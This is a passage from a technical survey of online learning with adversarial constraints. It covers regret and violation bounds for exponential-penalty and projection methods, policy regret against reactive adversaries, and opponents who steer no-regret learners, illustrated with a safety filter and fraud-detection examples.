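The right-hand side is an ordinary regret without constraints, for which gradient descent has a known bound: √2·D times the square root of the sum of squared slopes. The slope of F_t is at most (1 + Φ'(Q_t))/(2D), and the price never falls, so this bound is at most √T + Φ'(Q_T)·√T. With the chosen λ, the second term equals ½e^(λQ_T). Substituting it and rearranging leaves

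regret + ½e^(λQ_T) ≤ √T + 1.

Since the exponential is positive, regret is at most √T + 1. The violation bound uses the fact that regret is at least −T/2, because the learner can beat the comparator by at most 1/2 per round. Therefore e^(λQ_T) is at most T + 2√T + 2, and taking logarithms gives Q_T ≤ 2√T·ln(T + 2√T + 2). In the original units, Sinha and Vaze state the bounds as 2GD(√T + 1) for regret and 4GD·ln(2 + 4T)·√T for hard violation.

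The exponential matters because the learner's total loss may be as much as T/2 lower than its comparator's, and taking the logarithm reduces that difference to almost nothing. With Φ(Q) = Q² and a weight of √T on the losses, the same steps still give regret of order √T, but the violation is of order T^(3/4), the same rate as the earlier methods.

### How the method spends its allowance

For the filter, G and D are both 1. Over a million rounds, regret is at most 2,002 and hard violation is at most about 60,800, or about 0.06 per round. The violation bound is uninformative for runs of fewer than about 1,100 rounds, because it exceeds the total violation of a learner that overshoots by the maximum every round.

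The method can use up much of this allowance even when the limit never moves. Suppose the safe limit stays at 0.5 for a million rounds. Above 0.5, opening the filter further lowers the loss at a rate of 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of Φ'(Q), which starts at 1/2,000. The filter therefore opens fully within a few rounds and exceeds the limit by 0.5 each round. It starts to close only when Φ'(Q) reaches 1. By then the total violation is about 30,400 in the original units, and more than 60,000 rounds have passed.

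*Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) reports that Vaze and Sinha had already proved that √T·log T is the true worst-case order for this method, even when the action is a single number. A sharper analysis of the same algorithm therefore can't remove the logarithm.

The rates improve if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Regret is then of order log T and hard violation of order √(T·log T), and the violation falls to order log T if the learner's regret is not negative. The filter's loss is linear, so these better rates don't apply to it.

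Setting λ in the 2024 method also requires knowing T in advance. Sarkar and Sinha removed this requirement by letting λ shrink over time. A falling λ would lower the penalty for past violation, so they scale up the running total each round just enough to cancel this. After any number of rounds t, regret is then of order √t, and hard violation is of order √t up to logarithmic factors. A deployed filter rarely has a known end date, so this version suits it better.

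Good forecasts can lower both bounds. In *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Lekeufack and Jordan (2024) give the learner a forecast of each coming loss and constraint. Regret is then of order √E_f and hard violation of order √E_g·log T, where E_f and E_g are the total forecasting errors for losses and constraints. An adversary who knows the forecasts can remove this gain by making them wrong.

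Sinha and Vaze tested their algorithm on the credit card problem, using 284,807 transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A small neural network with ten hidden units learned from one transaction at a time. The area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, was about 0.92. The theorem does not cover this experiment because the losses of a neural network are generally not convex. The experiment also used an old data set, so the fraudsters could not respond to the detector.

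### A gradient step, then a projection

With the limit fixed at 0.5, a learner with full feedback can identify every setting above 0.5 as unsafe after one round. The exponential penalty does not use this information directly. Vaze and Sinha (2025) proposed a method that does in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*.

Let S_t be the set of actions that satisfy every constraint up to round t. This set can only shrink, and it always contains the always-safe actions. After round t, the learner takes a gradient step on the loss f_t alone and then projects onto S_t, which means moving to the nearest point in it. Projecting onto a convex set never takes the learner further from any point in the set. The comparator is in S_t, so the usual proof for gradient descent still works and regret is of order √T.

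The learner's action x_t comes from S_{t−1}, so it satisfies all the old constraints and can violate only the new one. The violation in round t is at most G times the distance from x_t to S_t. Total hard violation is therefore at most G times the sum of these distances over all rounds.

For the filter, S_t is the range from 0 to the lowest limit so far. In each round, the filter overshoots by at most the amount the new limit lowers the top of this range. These amounts add up to at most 1, so the total violation is at most 1 for any number of rounds. In the three-round example with limits of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, a filter that starts at 0.7 plays 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. Its total loss is −1.7, the same as before, but its hard violation is 0.3 instead of 0.4.

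However, the method keeps enforcing every past limit. If one round has a limit of 0, S_t contains only the setting 0 from then on, and the filter blocks everything. Its regret stays low because the comparator has to block everything too. An attacker can therefore disable the filter with a single such round. The exponential-penalty filter would open again soon afterwards, since a past violation raises its penalty for new violations but doesn't forbid any setting. The projecting learner also needs more computation and information. It has to project onto a set whose shape may grow more complicated with every round, and it needs the whole constraint function to work out S_t, while the exponential penalty needs only the values and slopes at the action played.

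In more than one dimension, the violation depends on the shapes of the sets. It stays constant if, for example, they are all balls or all polygons with sides parallel to the axes. For arbitrary shapes, Vaze and Sinha had no better bound than that of the exponential penalty method, so their algorithm switches to that method if its violation grows too large.

### Area and perimeter in two dimensions

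In two dimensions, an adversary can cut thin slices off the safe set from many directions, each time at the learner's current point. Researchers widely believed that this would force any algorithm with regret of order √T to have a hard violation of order √T. In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues proved that the violation of the projection method is at most of order T^(1/3).

Suppose a new constraint pushes the learner back by a distance p. Draw a line through the point where it lands, at right angles to the push. The whole of S_t lies on the far side of this line. Let w be the length of the part of the line that lies inside the old set S_{t−1}. The two ends of this part and the learner's old position form a triangle with base w and height p. The old set contains this triangle and the new set doesn't, so

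area lost ≥ ½pw.

Cutting off the corner also shortens the boundary:

perimeter lost ≥ √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

If w is short, the set loses nearly p from its perimeter. If w is long, the set loses only about p²/w from its perimeter, but the triangle is large, so the set loses a lot of area. The adversary's best choice of w is about √(Dp), and even then either the perimeter loss or 2/D times the area loss is at least p^(3/2)/√(2D).

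A set of diameter D has a perimeter of at most πD and an area of at most πD²/4, so the sum of p^(3/2) over all T rounds is at most a fixed multiple of D^(3/2). The total push is largest if the adversary spreads it evenly across rounds. Each push is then of order D·T^(−2/3), and the T pushes add up to order D·T^(1/3). With constants included, hard violation is at most 4GD·T^(1/3), which is 400 over a million rounds when G and D are 1.

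Using the perimeter alone would limit the sum of p² rather than of p^(3/2), and the same calculation would then give only √T. The paper's attempt to extend the argument to three dimensions, using volume and surface area, gave results worse than √T.

They also thought that T^(1/3) was too pessimistic, because the proof treats each round separately and ignores the order of the pushes. They conjectured that in two dimensions the method's violation stays constant.

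### More dimensions, and a lower bound

*Improved Guarantees for Constrained Online Convex Optimization via Self-Contraction* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) then proved an upper bound of order √T for any number of dimensions. The proof uses self-contracted curves, which are paths on which no step increases the distance to any later point. Such a path has a maximum length inside a bounded region, and this limits how far the constraints can push the learner.

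That length depends heavily on the number of dimensions d. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) reports that the factor in the earlier analysis is of order d^(d/2). This factor multiplies the bound without changing the exponent of T. With eight dimensions it is 4,096, and multiplying by √T = 1,000 gives about 4.1 million, more than the million rounds of the run.

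Sarkar and Chakrabartty reduce the factor to order √(d·log d) with a different algorithm. It keeps a point z_t that satisfies all constraints so far and plays it one round later, so the violation in each round is at most G times the distance between consecutive points. To keep these distances short, it uses a method from convex-body chasing, a geometric problem in which a player has to stay inside a shrinking set while moving as little as possible. A short path may still have high losses, so the algorithm checks the cumulative loss before each move and, if the check fails, jumps to the best point that is still safe. For strongly convex losses, regret and hard violation are both of order log T.

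With ten dimensions, the new factor is about 5, compared with 100,000 for the old one. It still grows with d, while the exponential penalty's bound has no such factor. Ignoring constants, √(d·log d) overtakes log T at around 50 dimensions in a run of a million rounds, and beyond that the exponential penalty has the better guarantee. Sarkar and Chakrabartty's algorithm also assumes that the learner can find the exact best safe point whenever it needs to. They leave open whether operations that take less computation would suffice.

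In July 2026, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze proved a lower bound that contradicts their own conjecture of constant violation. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), where OGD stands for online gradient descent, constructs losses and constraints for which the projection method has a hard violation of at least order T^((d−1)/(2d)), or T^(1/4) in two dimensions. The abstract gives this rate with an O, which denotes an upper bound, but the theorem proves it as a lower bound, written with an Ω.

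The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, where the action set is a disc. The adversary draws about √T nested circles inside it, the innermost half as wide as the disc, and marks about T^(1/4) points on each. The learner starts at the first point. The adversary then reveals a constraint that cuts off a thin cap around the learner and leaves all the other marked points safe. This pushes the learner back by a distance of order 1/√T. Over the next T^(1/4) or so rounds, the losses lead the learner to the next point, where the adversary cuts again. When no marked points are left on a circle, the process continues on the next one in.

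For a million rounds, ignoring constants, there are 1,000 circles with about 32 points each, or roughly 32,000 cuts. Each cut causes a violation of about 0.001, for a total of about 32. The inner half of the disc is safe throughout, so the run satisfies the assumption. The adversary does not have to watch the learner, because the projection method is deterministic and anyone who knows the algorithm and its starting point can write out the whole sequence in advance.

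The update in the March paper has an extra step, projecting onto S_{t−1} before projecting onto S_t. This step changes nothing in the lower-bound construction, so the lower bound also refutes the conjecture for the March version.

The projection method's worst-case violation therefore lies between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3) in two dimensions, and between T^(1/3) and √T in three. As the number of dimensions grows, the lower bound approaches √T, so no upper bound with an exponent below 1/2 can hold for this method in every dimension.

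### Whether another algorithm could do better

The July construction works only against the projection method. Sinha and Vaze proved that an adversary can force both regret and hard violation to order √T at once against any algorithm, but their proof applies only when there are at least as many dimensions as rounds. It doesn't cover a learner with a million rounds and a few dozen adjustable numbers.

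For a fixed number of dimensions d, the best general lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues report is √T for regret together with √d for violation, and the violation bound does not grow with T. The projection method already achieves regret of order √T and constant violation in one dimension, and none of these results rules out another algorithm doing the same in any higher fixed dimension.

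A learner that accepts more regret can have much less violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) lets the user set this balance through a number β between 0 and 1. According to Balasundaram and colleagues, regret is of order √(dT) + T^β and violation is of order d·T^(1−β), ignoring logarithmic factors. The computation per round is of order T^d, which is a trillion operations for a million rounds and two dimensions, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

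The table gives the rates for a million rounds, without constants or dimension factors. The last row also omits logarithms. The first two rows use terminal violation, and the others use hard violation.

| Method | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known limits (2012) | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Changing limits, safety margin required (2017) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changing limits, no margin (2022) | 1,000 | 31,600 |
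| Exponential penalty (2024) | 1,000 | 13,800 |
| Gradient step and projection, one dimension | 1,000 | 1 |
| Gradient step and projection, two dimensions | 1,000 | worst case between 32 and 100 |
| Gradient step and projection, three dimensions | 1,000 | worst case between 100 and 1,000 |
| Adjustable balance with β = 3/4 (2025) | 31,600 | 32 |

A low total violation can still include a large violation in a single round. The bound of 1 for the filter allows one round in which the filter was fully open when it should have been fully closed. If breaching the limit does irreversible harm, that round may matter more than all the others, and only a guarantee of zero violation would prevent it.

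### Zero violation, if the limits move slowly

If the adversary sees the filter's setting before choosing the limit, it can always choose a limit just below that setting, unless the setting is 0. The learner can therefore avoid all violations only if it already knows a safe action and always takes it, or if something restricts the adversary.

One option is to restrict how fast the adversary can change the constraint. Suppose the filter's limit can move by at most 0.01 per round in either direction, and the learner knows this bound and a safe starting setting. After the first round, it can always play 0.01 below the last limit it saw. This setting is always safe and at most 0.02 below the current limit.

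Hamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove zero violation with sublinear regret for slowly changing constraints in general. One part of their algorithm picks the actions and another adjusts the penalty on the constraint. Regret is measured against a demanding comparator, which may play the best safe action in each round. Let V be the total change in the losses and constraints over T rounds. For convex losses, the regret is of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) in one case and V^(1/7)·T^(6/7) in another. With V = 1,000 and a million rounds, these are about 100,000 and 373,000. If V grows in proportion to T, both bounds do too, and they no longer guarantee anything about the losses.

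Aggarwal notes two further conditions: the learner must see the constraints exactly, and some action must satisfy them with a margin. These conditions suit a machine that wears out gradually much better than an attacker who can change tactics suddenly.

The learner can do even better if the constraint is fixed. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* gives an algorithm that satisfies a fixed constraint in every round and keeps regret at order √T, using only the constraint's value and slope at the actions it plays. The adversary in that theorem chooses the losses but not the constraint.

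### Tasks with several steps

So far, actions in one round have not affected later rounds, but in practice they often do. A delivery robot that takes a shortcut through a crowded hall has to deal with the crowd for the next few minutes. The standard model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process. In each episode the learner passes through a series of states, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. Every step brings a reward and a cost. The learner chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action or a mix of actions for each state, and the limit applies to the policy's expected total cost over an episode.

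*An Optimistic Algorithm for Online CMDPs with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) lets an adversary change the constraints from one episode to the next. Instead of an always-safe action, it assumes that some policy meets the limit in every episode. The algorithm needs no safety margin, and the learner doesn't need to know a safe policy beforehand. Over K episodes, the algorithm keeps both regret and hard violation at order √K.

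The adversary still cannot change how actions lead from one state to another. This is a substantial restriction if the task involves opponents, because their behaviour helps determine the next state. Another weakness, shared with the results of Stradi and colleagues, is that hard violation applies to the policy's expected cost, so a policy can count as safe even if many of its episodes exceed the limit.

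## Proofs about opponents who react to the learner or steer it

The guarantees with an always-safe comparator hold for every sequence of losses and limits, so they also hold against an adversary who reacts to the learner. But such an adversary can make them worthless by punishing an early action in every later round, because the comparator then receives the same punishment. An opponent with its own payoff can also steer a learner with zero regret into the actions that benefit the opponent most.

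### When low regret means nothing

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner facing a reactive adversary can get low ordinary regret either by lowering its own losses or by raising the comparator's. They describe a learner that does the second as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that whenever the learner plays one particular action, the adversary makes every action cost 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action loses 1 per round, but any fixed action would lose just as much on the same recorded costs, so the learner's regret stays close to zero.

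Policy regret fixes this by letting the adversary react to the comparator too. But no learner can keep policy regret low against every reactive adversary. Some action y has a probability p > 0 of being the learner's first action. The adversary gives every action a loss of 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, it gives every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing any other fixed action would have given a loss of 0, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within each round. A learner with ten actions must play one of them first with probability at least 1/10, so over a million rounds the adversary can force a policy regret of about 100,000.

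An adversary can hurt a particular algorithm without remembering a single round for that long. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps a probability for each action. An adversary who copies its calculations can set each action's loss equal to that action's current probability. This pushes the probabilities towards equality, so with k actions the learner loses about 1/k in every round. A player who stuck to one action would have had a sublinear total loss against the same adversary.

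*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives a game in which a learner can have no regret by one measure and regret of about T/2 over T rounds by the other. If the learner's last two actions were the same, repeating that action earns 1/2 and switching earns 1. If they were different, every action earns 0. A learner that repeats one action forever earns 1/2 per round and has no policy regret. Its ordinary regret is about T/2, because with its past actions held fixed, switching would have earned 1 in every round. A learner that alternates between two actions earns nothing, yet its ordinary regret is zero and its policy regret is about T/2. The paper concludes that no way of playing can keep both low, but this does not follow from these payoffs. A learner that plays each action twice before switching earns 1 and 0 alternately, which averages 1/2, and after the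 first few rounds neither regret grows.

The same paper proves that low regret does imply low policy regret when both players use no-regret algorithms that change their play only gradually, as EXP3 does. This result applies much better to two firms setting prices with standard software than to an attacker who can change tactics suddenly.

### A filter whose first setting decides everything

An adversary can produce the same effect through the limits alone. The following example, which is not from any of these papers, needs only the filter from the earlier sections. Settings x range from 0 to 1, and the loss is −x. Every setting is safe in round 1. In all later rounds, only x = 0 is safe if the learner's first setting was 1/2 or more, and every setting is safe if it was below 1/2.

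Suppose the learner uses the gradient step with projection and starts at 0.7. It violates no constraint in round 1, so it opens the filter a little further in round 2, exceeds the new limit of 0 by at most 1, and then plays 0 in every later round. Its total reward over a million rounds is less than 2, where a loss of −x counts as a reward of x. Its hard violation is at most 1 and its regret is negative, so it easily meets both of its guarantees. A filter fixed at 0.49 would have kept every setting safe and received a total reward of 490,000.

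The always-safe comparator does not capture this because it depends on the learner's own record. Once the learner has started high, 0 is the only always-safe setting.

Other algorithms with good violation bounds do little better. With the limit at 0, the constraint value equals the setting, so the learner exceeds the limit by exactly as much as it earns. The exponential-penalty method has a hard violation of at most about 60,800 over a million rounds, so it earns at most about 0.06 per round.

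If the learner starts below 1/2, the adversary can reverse the trigger, so that a first setting below 1/2 makes every setting except 0 unsafe and a first setting of 1/2 or more leaves every setting safe. A filter fixed at 1 would then have earned 1,000,000. Starting at random does not help against an adversary who knows the algorithm. Suppose the learner starts at 1/2 or more with probability p and its violation is sublinear. Its expected policy regret is then at least about (p − 1/2)T under the original trigger and at least about (1 − p)T under the reversed one, and the larger of these bounds is at least T/4 for every p.

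This can happen without malice, as when a regulator permanently shuts down a service after one bad launch day.

### Batches for opponents with short memories

A learner can recover if the adversary forgets. Arora and colleagues assume that the loss in a round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. A cost for switching actions is an example with m = 1. They then turn any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret:

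1. Divide the rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each batch, take one action from the algorithm and play it for the whole batch.
3. At the end, give the algorithm the average loss over the batch as if it were the loss of a single round.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so it sets the losses it would have set if the learner had always played that action. The first m rounds still reflect earlier actions, and they can distort the comparison by at most m per batch. If the original algorithm has regret at most R(J) over J rounds, policy regret is at most

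τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

With R(J) = √J, a million rounds, m = 1 and batches of 100, the three terms are 10,000, 10,000 and 100, so policy regret is about 0.02 per round. With longer batches, the opponent's reactions to earlier batches affect fewer rounds, but the algorithm has fewer chances to learn. The best batch length is of order T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3) for a fixed set of actions. According to Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that a learner with bandit feedback cannot improve on that order.

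The batching theorem covers losses but not limits, and limits are harder to handle even when the adversary remembers only one round. Suppose the filter's limit is 0.2 after any setting above 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. A filter fixed at 0.5 would always be safe. But if a learner plays 0.7 for a batch, the limit drops to 0.2, and 0.5 no longer counts as always safe because it exceeds that limit. The regret theorems then no longer bound the learner's regret against 0.5, and the projection method, which enforces every past limit, keeps the filter at or below 0.2 from then on.

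### Opponents that remember through their own actions

A short memory also restricts an opponent less if the opponent can see its own past actions. An attacker who follows the rule "attack if I attacked in the last round" remembers only one round, but a single provocation in round 1 can start an attack that never ends. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) show in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that players who pass information forward in this way can make sublinear regret impossible, even with a memory of one round.

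Their measure, repeated policy regret, allows both the opponent and the comparator to respond to the history of play. They illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 each. Copying has linear ordinary regret, because defecting against a long record of cooperation would have earned more, but its repeated policy regret is sublinear.

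Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can keep this measure sublinear only if the comparator's strategy changes slowly and both the comparator and the opponent are limited in how they can respond to past play. Their algorithms use a precise form of the second condition. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probabilities they give to any action may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 1/2 and L = 10, the difference is less than 0.05%. The condition also applies when L is zero, which rules out the unforgiving attacker, because an opponent cannot attack with certainty after one history and never after another.

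One of their algorithms, for opponents that change slowly, applies constrained online learning. In each round the learner proposes a joint pattern of play for everyone, then sees how the opponents would have responded. Any mismatch between the proposal and that response counts as a constraint violation. To reduce average regret to ε, the method needs at least order Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ is the total change in the opponents' and the comparator's strategies. With Δ fixed, halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds.

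### Games in which the opponent also changes the situation

In the multi-step constrained tasks, the adversary could change the limits but not how actions lead from one state to the next. Markov games remove this restriction because the next state depends on both players' actions. The learner commits to a policy for each episode, and the opponent chooses a policy in response to the learner's present and past policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show which opponents make low policy regret possible.

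| Opponent | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| Remembers everything | order T for every learner |
| Short memory, but its way of responding may change | at least √T times a factor exponential in episode length |
| Short memory and a fixed way of responding | at least order T or the number of learner policies, whichever is smaller |
| Also responds similarly to similar policies | order √T is achievable |

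It is not enough for the opponent to respond by a fixed rule, because the rule can treat every policy differently, and the learner then has to try them one at a time. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, there are 2^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^30. Any realistic run has fewer episodes than that, so the lower bound is effectively linear. The learner can do better only if trying one policy gives it information about how the opponent responds to others.

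*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to learners that see only part of the situation, such as a security system that cannot observe an attacker's preparations. The algorithm chooses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that fits the data. After each change of policy, it discards the first m − 1 episodes, where m is the length of the opponent's memory in episodes, because the opponent is still responding to old policies. To limit how many episodes it discards, the algorithm keeps a policy for up to 2, then 4, then 8 episodes, and so on. A statistical test ends a period early if new data contradict the model. Without this test, a policy chosen on poor information could stay in use for a constant share of the run.

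Arora also proves that √T is the best possible rate, even when the opponent never reacts. This rate is better than the batching method's T^(2/3), but it requires the opponent to follow a fixed response rule, with responses that vary smoothly with the learner's policy. The trigger filter fails both the memory condition and the smoothness condition, because its first round affects every later round and settings of 0.49 and 0.5 lead to opposite outcomes. These theorems for Markov games also cover only reward, so they give no bound on constraint violation.

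### An opponent that earns T against a learner with zero regret

The adversary in the trigger example gains nothing by reacting to the learner. A strategic opponent tries to maximize its own payoff, and Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how much it can gain from knowing what type of algorithm it faces. Each cell in their game's payoff table lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

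| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, +0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

The 0.02 stands for a small number that shrinks to zero in the theorem as the run gets longer.

Suppose first that the two play only once and the opponent has to announce the probabilities of Top and Bottom before the learner chooses. The most the opponent can earn this way is called the Stackelberg value. If it announces Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner's best reply is Middle and the opponent gets −2. If it announces Bottom with probability 1/2 or less, no column gives the opponent more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

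The learner and the opponent now play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far. The opponent plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The table shows what each action would have earned the learner up to that point.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +10 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 | Right |
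| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 | – |

For the first 500 rounds, the learner plays Left and the opponent earns nothing. The opponent then plays Bottom, and after about ten rounds Left has lost its lead and the learner moves to Right, where the opponent earns 2 per round. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half, so its total catches up only when the game ends. The opponent earns about 980. The learner's total is 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its regret is zero.

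Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan earns T, minus a sublinear amount, against any mean-based learner. A learner is mean-based if it gives very little probability to any action whose total payoff has fallen far behind another's. Common versions of EXP3, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are mean-based. Such learners respond to totals, so they change course late. An opponent who knows this can spend the first half of a run making the right reply look terrible. A fraudster who sends weeks of harmless messages before a large batch of spam exploits the same delay. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can take almost all the gains from trade when the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm.

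### Why swap regret caps the gain

In the example, the learner should have played Middle whenever it played Right. Ordinary regret does not capture this mistake because it considers only replacing all actions with the same one. Swap regret also considers rules such as "replace every Right with Middle, and leave the rest alone". This rule would have gained the learner about 490 points, so the learner's swap regret is about half of T. Blum and Mansour gave a method that converts any no-regret algorithm into one with sublinear swap regret.

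An opponent facing a learner with sublinear swap regret can exceed the Stackelberg value per round by only a sublinear total. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the opponent played some mix of Top and Bottom. Right must have been close to the best reply to that mix, since otherwise the learner would have done better by swapping Right for another action. The opponent could therefore have announced the same mix in the single game and received about the same payoff, so its average payoff in those rounds cannot be much above the Stackelberg value. The same argument works for every action the learner used often.

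Ordinary low regret is enough to give this protection to a learner with only two actions. Ordinary regret doesn't cover the rule that exchanges the two actions, but the gain from that rule equals the gain from always playing one action plus the gain from always playing the other. A filter that is either fully open or fully shut is therefore immune to this kind of steering. Any no-regret learner is also immune in a zero-sum game, where the opponent gains exactly what the learner loses, because low regret guarantees the learner its share of the game's value and leaves the opponent no more than the rest. Fraud is usually not zero-sum, since a bank that blocks a legitimate payment loses a customer while the fraudster gains nothing.

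Under the cap, the opponent can still earn up to the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the game, an opponent can get as close as it likes to that value against any no-regret learner by playing nearly the mixed strategy it would have announced. If the Stackelberg outcome is bad for the learner, low swap regret does not improve it.

### Swap regret under limits

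Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, study a forecaster that predicts the outcome of each round. Each decision-maker then takes the best action among those that look safe under the forecast. The paper defines constrained swap regret, which compares the result with rules that replace each action by an always-safe one. The guarantees cover every stretch of consecutive rounds, so the comparator may change from one stretch to the next. For constraint violation, the paper bounds only the signed sum of constraint values.

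The cap on a steering opponent does not directly apply here, because it depends on counting the swap from Right to Middle. If the opponent can also make Middle unsafe in one round, Middle is not always-safe on any stretch that includes that round, so the swap does not count there. The opponent would have to make Middle unsafe again every so often, since the guarantee also applies to the stretches in between. This makes steering harder but does not rule it out.

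Constrained swap regret does not protect against triggers either. If the filter starts high, 0 is the only safe setting from round 2 on, and a learner that stays at 0 has no swap regret over any later stretch of rounds. Like ordinary regret, the measure uses the limits that occurred, regardless of what caused them.

### How much protection there is in a hard planning problem

The opponent's plan in the 2×3 game has two steps, but in larger games the best plan can be hard to find. In July 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a small fixed amount of the best plan's. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) The result holds for every deterministic mean-based learner whose probabilities respond fast enough to differences in total payoff,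 even if the opponent knows the learner's exact rule and can mix its actions in every round.

The proof builds a game from a network of points, some of them joined by lines. The opponent can "activate" a point, which makes a matching learner action attractive, and then "harvest" it, which gives the opponent a reward of 1 whenever the learner takes that action. Activating two joined points makes another learner action, the alarm, even more attractive, and the opponent gets nothing when the learner takes it. Activations are permanent, so the opponent does well only if it activates points that are not joined to each other. A near-optimal plan would therefore reveal a large set of points with no lines between them, and finding such a set is known to be hard even to approximate roughly.

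This gives a defender little reassurance. The hard games are artificial, and the number of actions in them grows with the length of the run. The theorem also assumes exactly specified payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the problem stays hard when those payoffs are changed slightly at random. Most importantly, the theorem is about finding a nearly optimal plan, and a fraudster needs only a profitable one. The fraudster can efficiently compute the best mix to announce in a single game, and using that mix already secures close to the Stackelberg value. In zero-sum games even the planning is easy, because an opponent who plays the best reply to the learner's current probabilities earns within the learner's regret bound of the optimum.

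Keeping the learner's payoffs secret seems a more promising defence. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the opponent uses, some no-regret learner can hide which game it is playing and keep the opponent a constant amount per round below its Stackelberg value in one of the games. But secrecy fails if the opponent knows enough about the learner's update rule. The opponent can then work out the learner's payoffs from its responses in a sublinear number of rounds, and steer the learner for the rest of the run. Zhang and colleagues prove this for two-action learners that always move towards higher payoff, and for a common gradient-based method with known step sizes.

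Protecting a learner against steering can even make it easier for an opponent to work out how the learner responds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis report a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli on opponents who do not know the learner's payoffs. In some games, such an opponent finds its best commitment quickly if the learner has low swap regret, but needs exponentially many rounds if the learner is mean-based.

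### Defenders who commit first

A defender can also avoid being steered by giving up the update rule and announcing a fixed strategy. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a random schedule of patrols or inspections, and the attacker observes the probabilities and picks the best target. The defender now has the opponent's role from the steering game.

In an invented example, a defender can inspect one of two channels each day. An attack on an uninspected channel does 3 units of harm on channel A and 1 on channel B, and inspection prevents all harm. If the defender knows nothing about the attacker, it should inspect A 75% of the time, which limits expected harm to 0.75 on either channel. If it knows that the attacker values both channels equally, it can do better by inspecting A 51% of the time. The attacker then prefers B, and expected harm falls to 0.51.

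The lower figure depends on knowing the attacker's payoffs accurately. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible would choose A under the 51% schedule and cause an expected harm of 1.47. The original attacker would also choose A under a 49% schedule, raising expected harm to 1.53. Such a jump violates the smoothness condition in Arora's theorem, so the theorem does not cover attackers who respond optimally.

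A defender with few possible schedules can still learn the best one by trial. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that when the opponent remembers only the current policy and replies optimally to it, the benchmark in policy regret is exactly the Stackelberg value. The learner can then treat each policy as one arm of a bandit problem. With 20 schedules and a million rounds, policy regret is about 4,500, ignoring constants, so the defender loses on average less than 0.005 per round compared with the best of the 20.

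That calculation assumes that the attacker always takes the best target today. An attacker who thinks ahead can pass up good targets while the defender is testing schedules, so that a bad schedule looks safe. The impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues shows that an attacker with low regret can hide its payoffs well enough to keep the defender from getting its Stackelberg value.

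## Proved limits when the reported cost is false

A strategic opponent influences the learner by choosing the true costs. If the reported costs can also be wrong, the learner's guarantees depend on whether the errors cancel out. Noise that averages to zero does little harm when rounds under the limit can offset rounds over it, but it can rule out any useful bound on hard violation. Deliberately false reports add a loss proportional to the total size of the errors under all three measures of violation, and no algorithm that sees only the reports can remove that loss.

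### Honest noise

In Aggarwal's model, the learner sees the constraint value plus an error with mean zero and variance at most σ². The adversary may see the learner's action before choosing the loss and constraint functions, but it cannot foresee the error.

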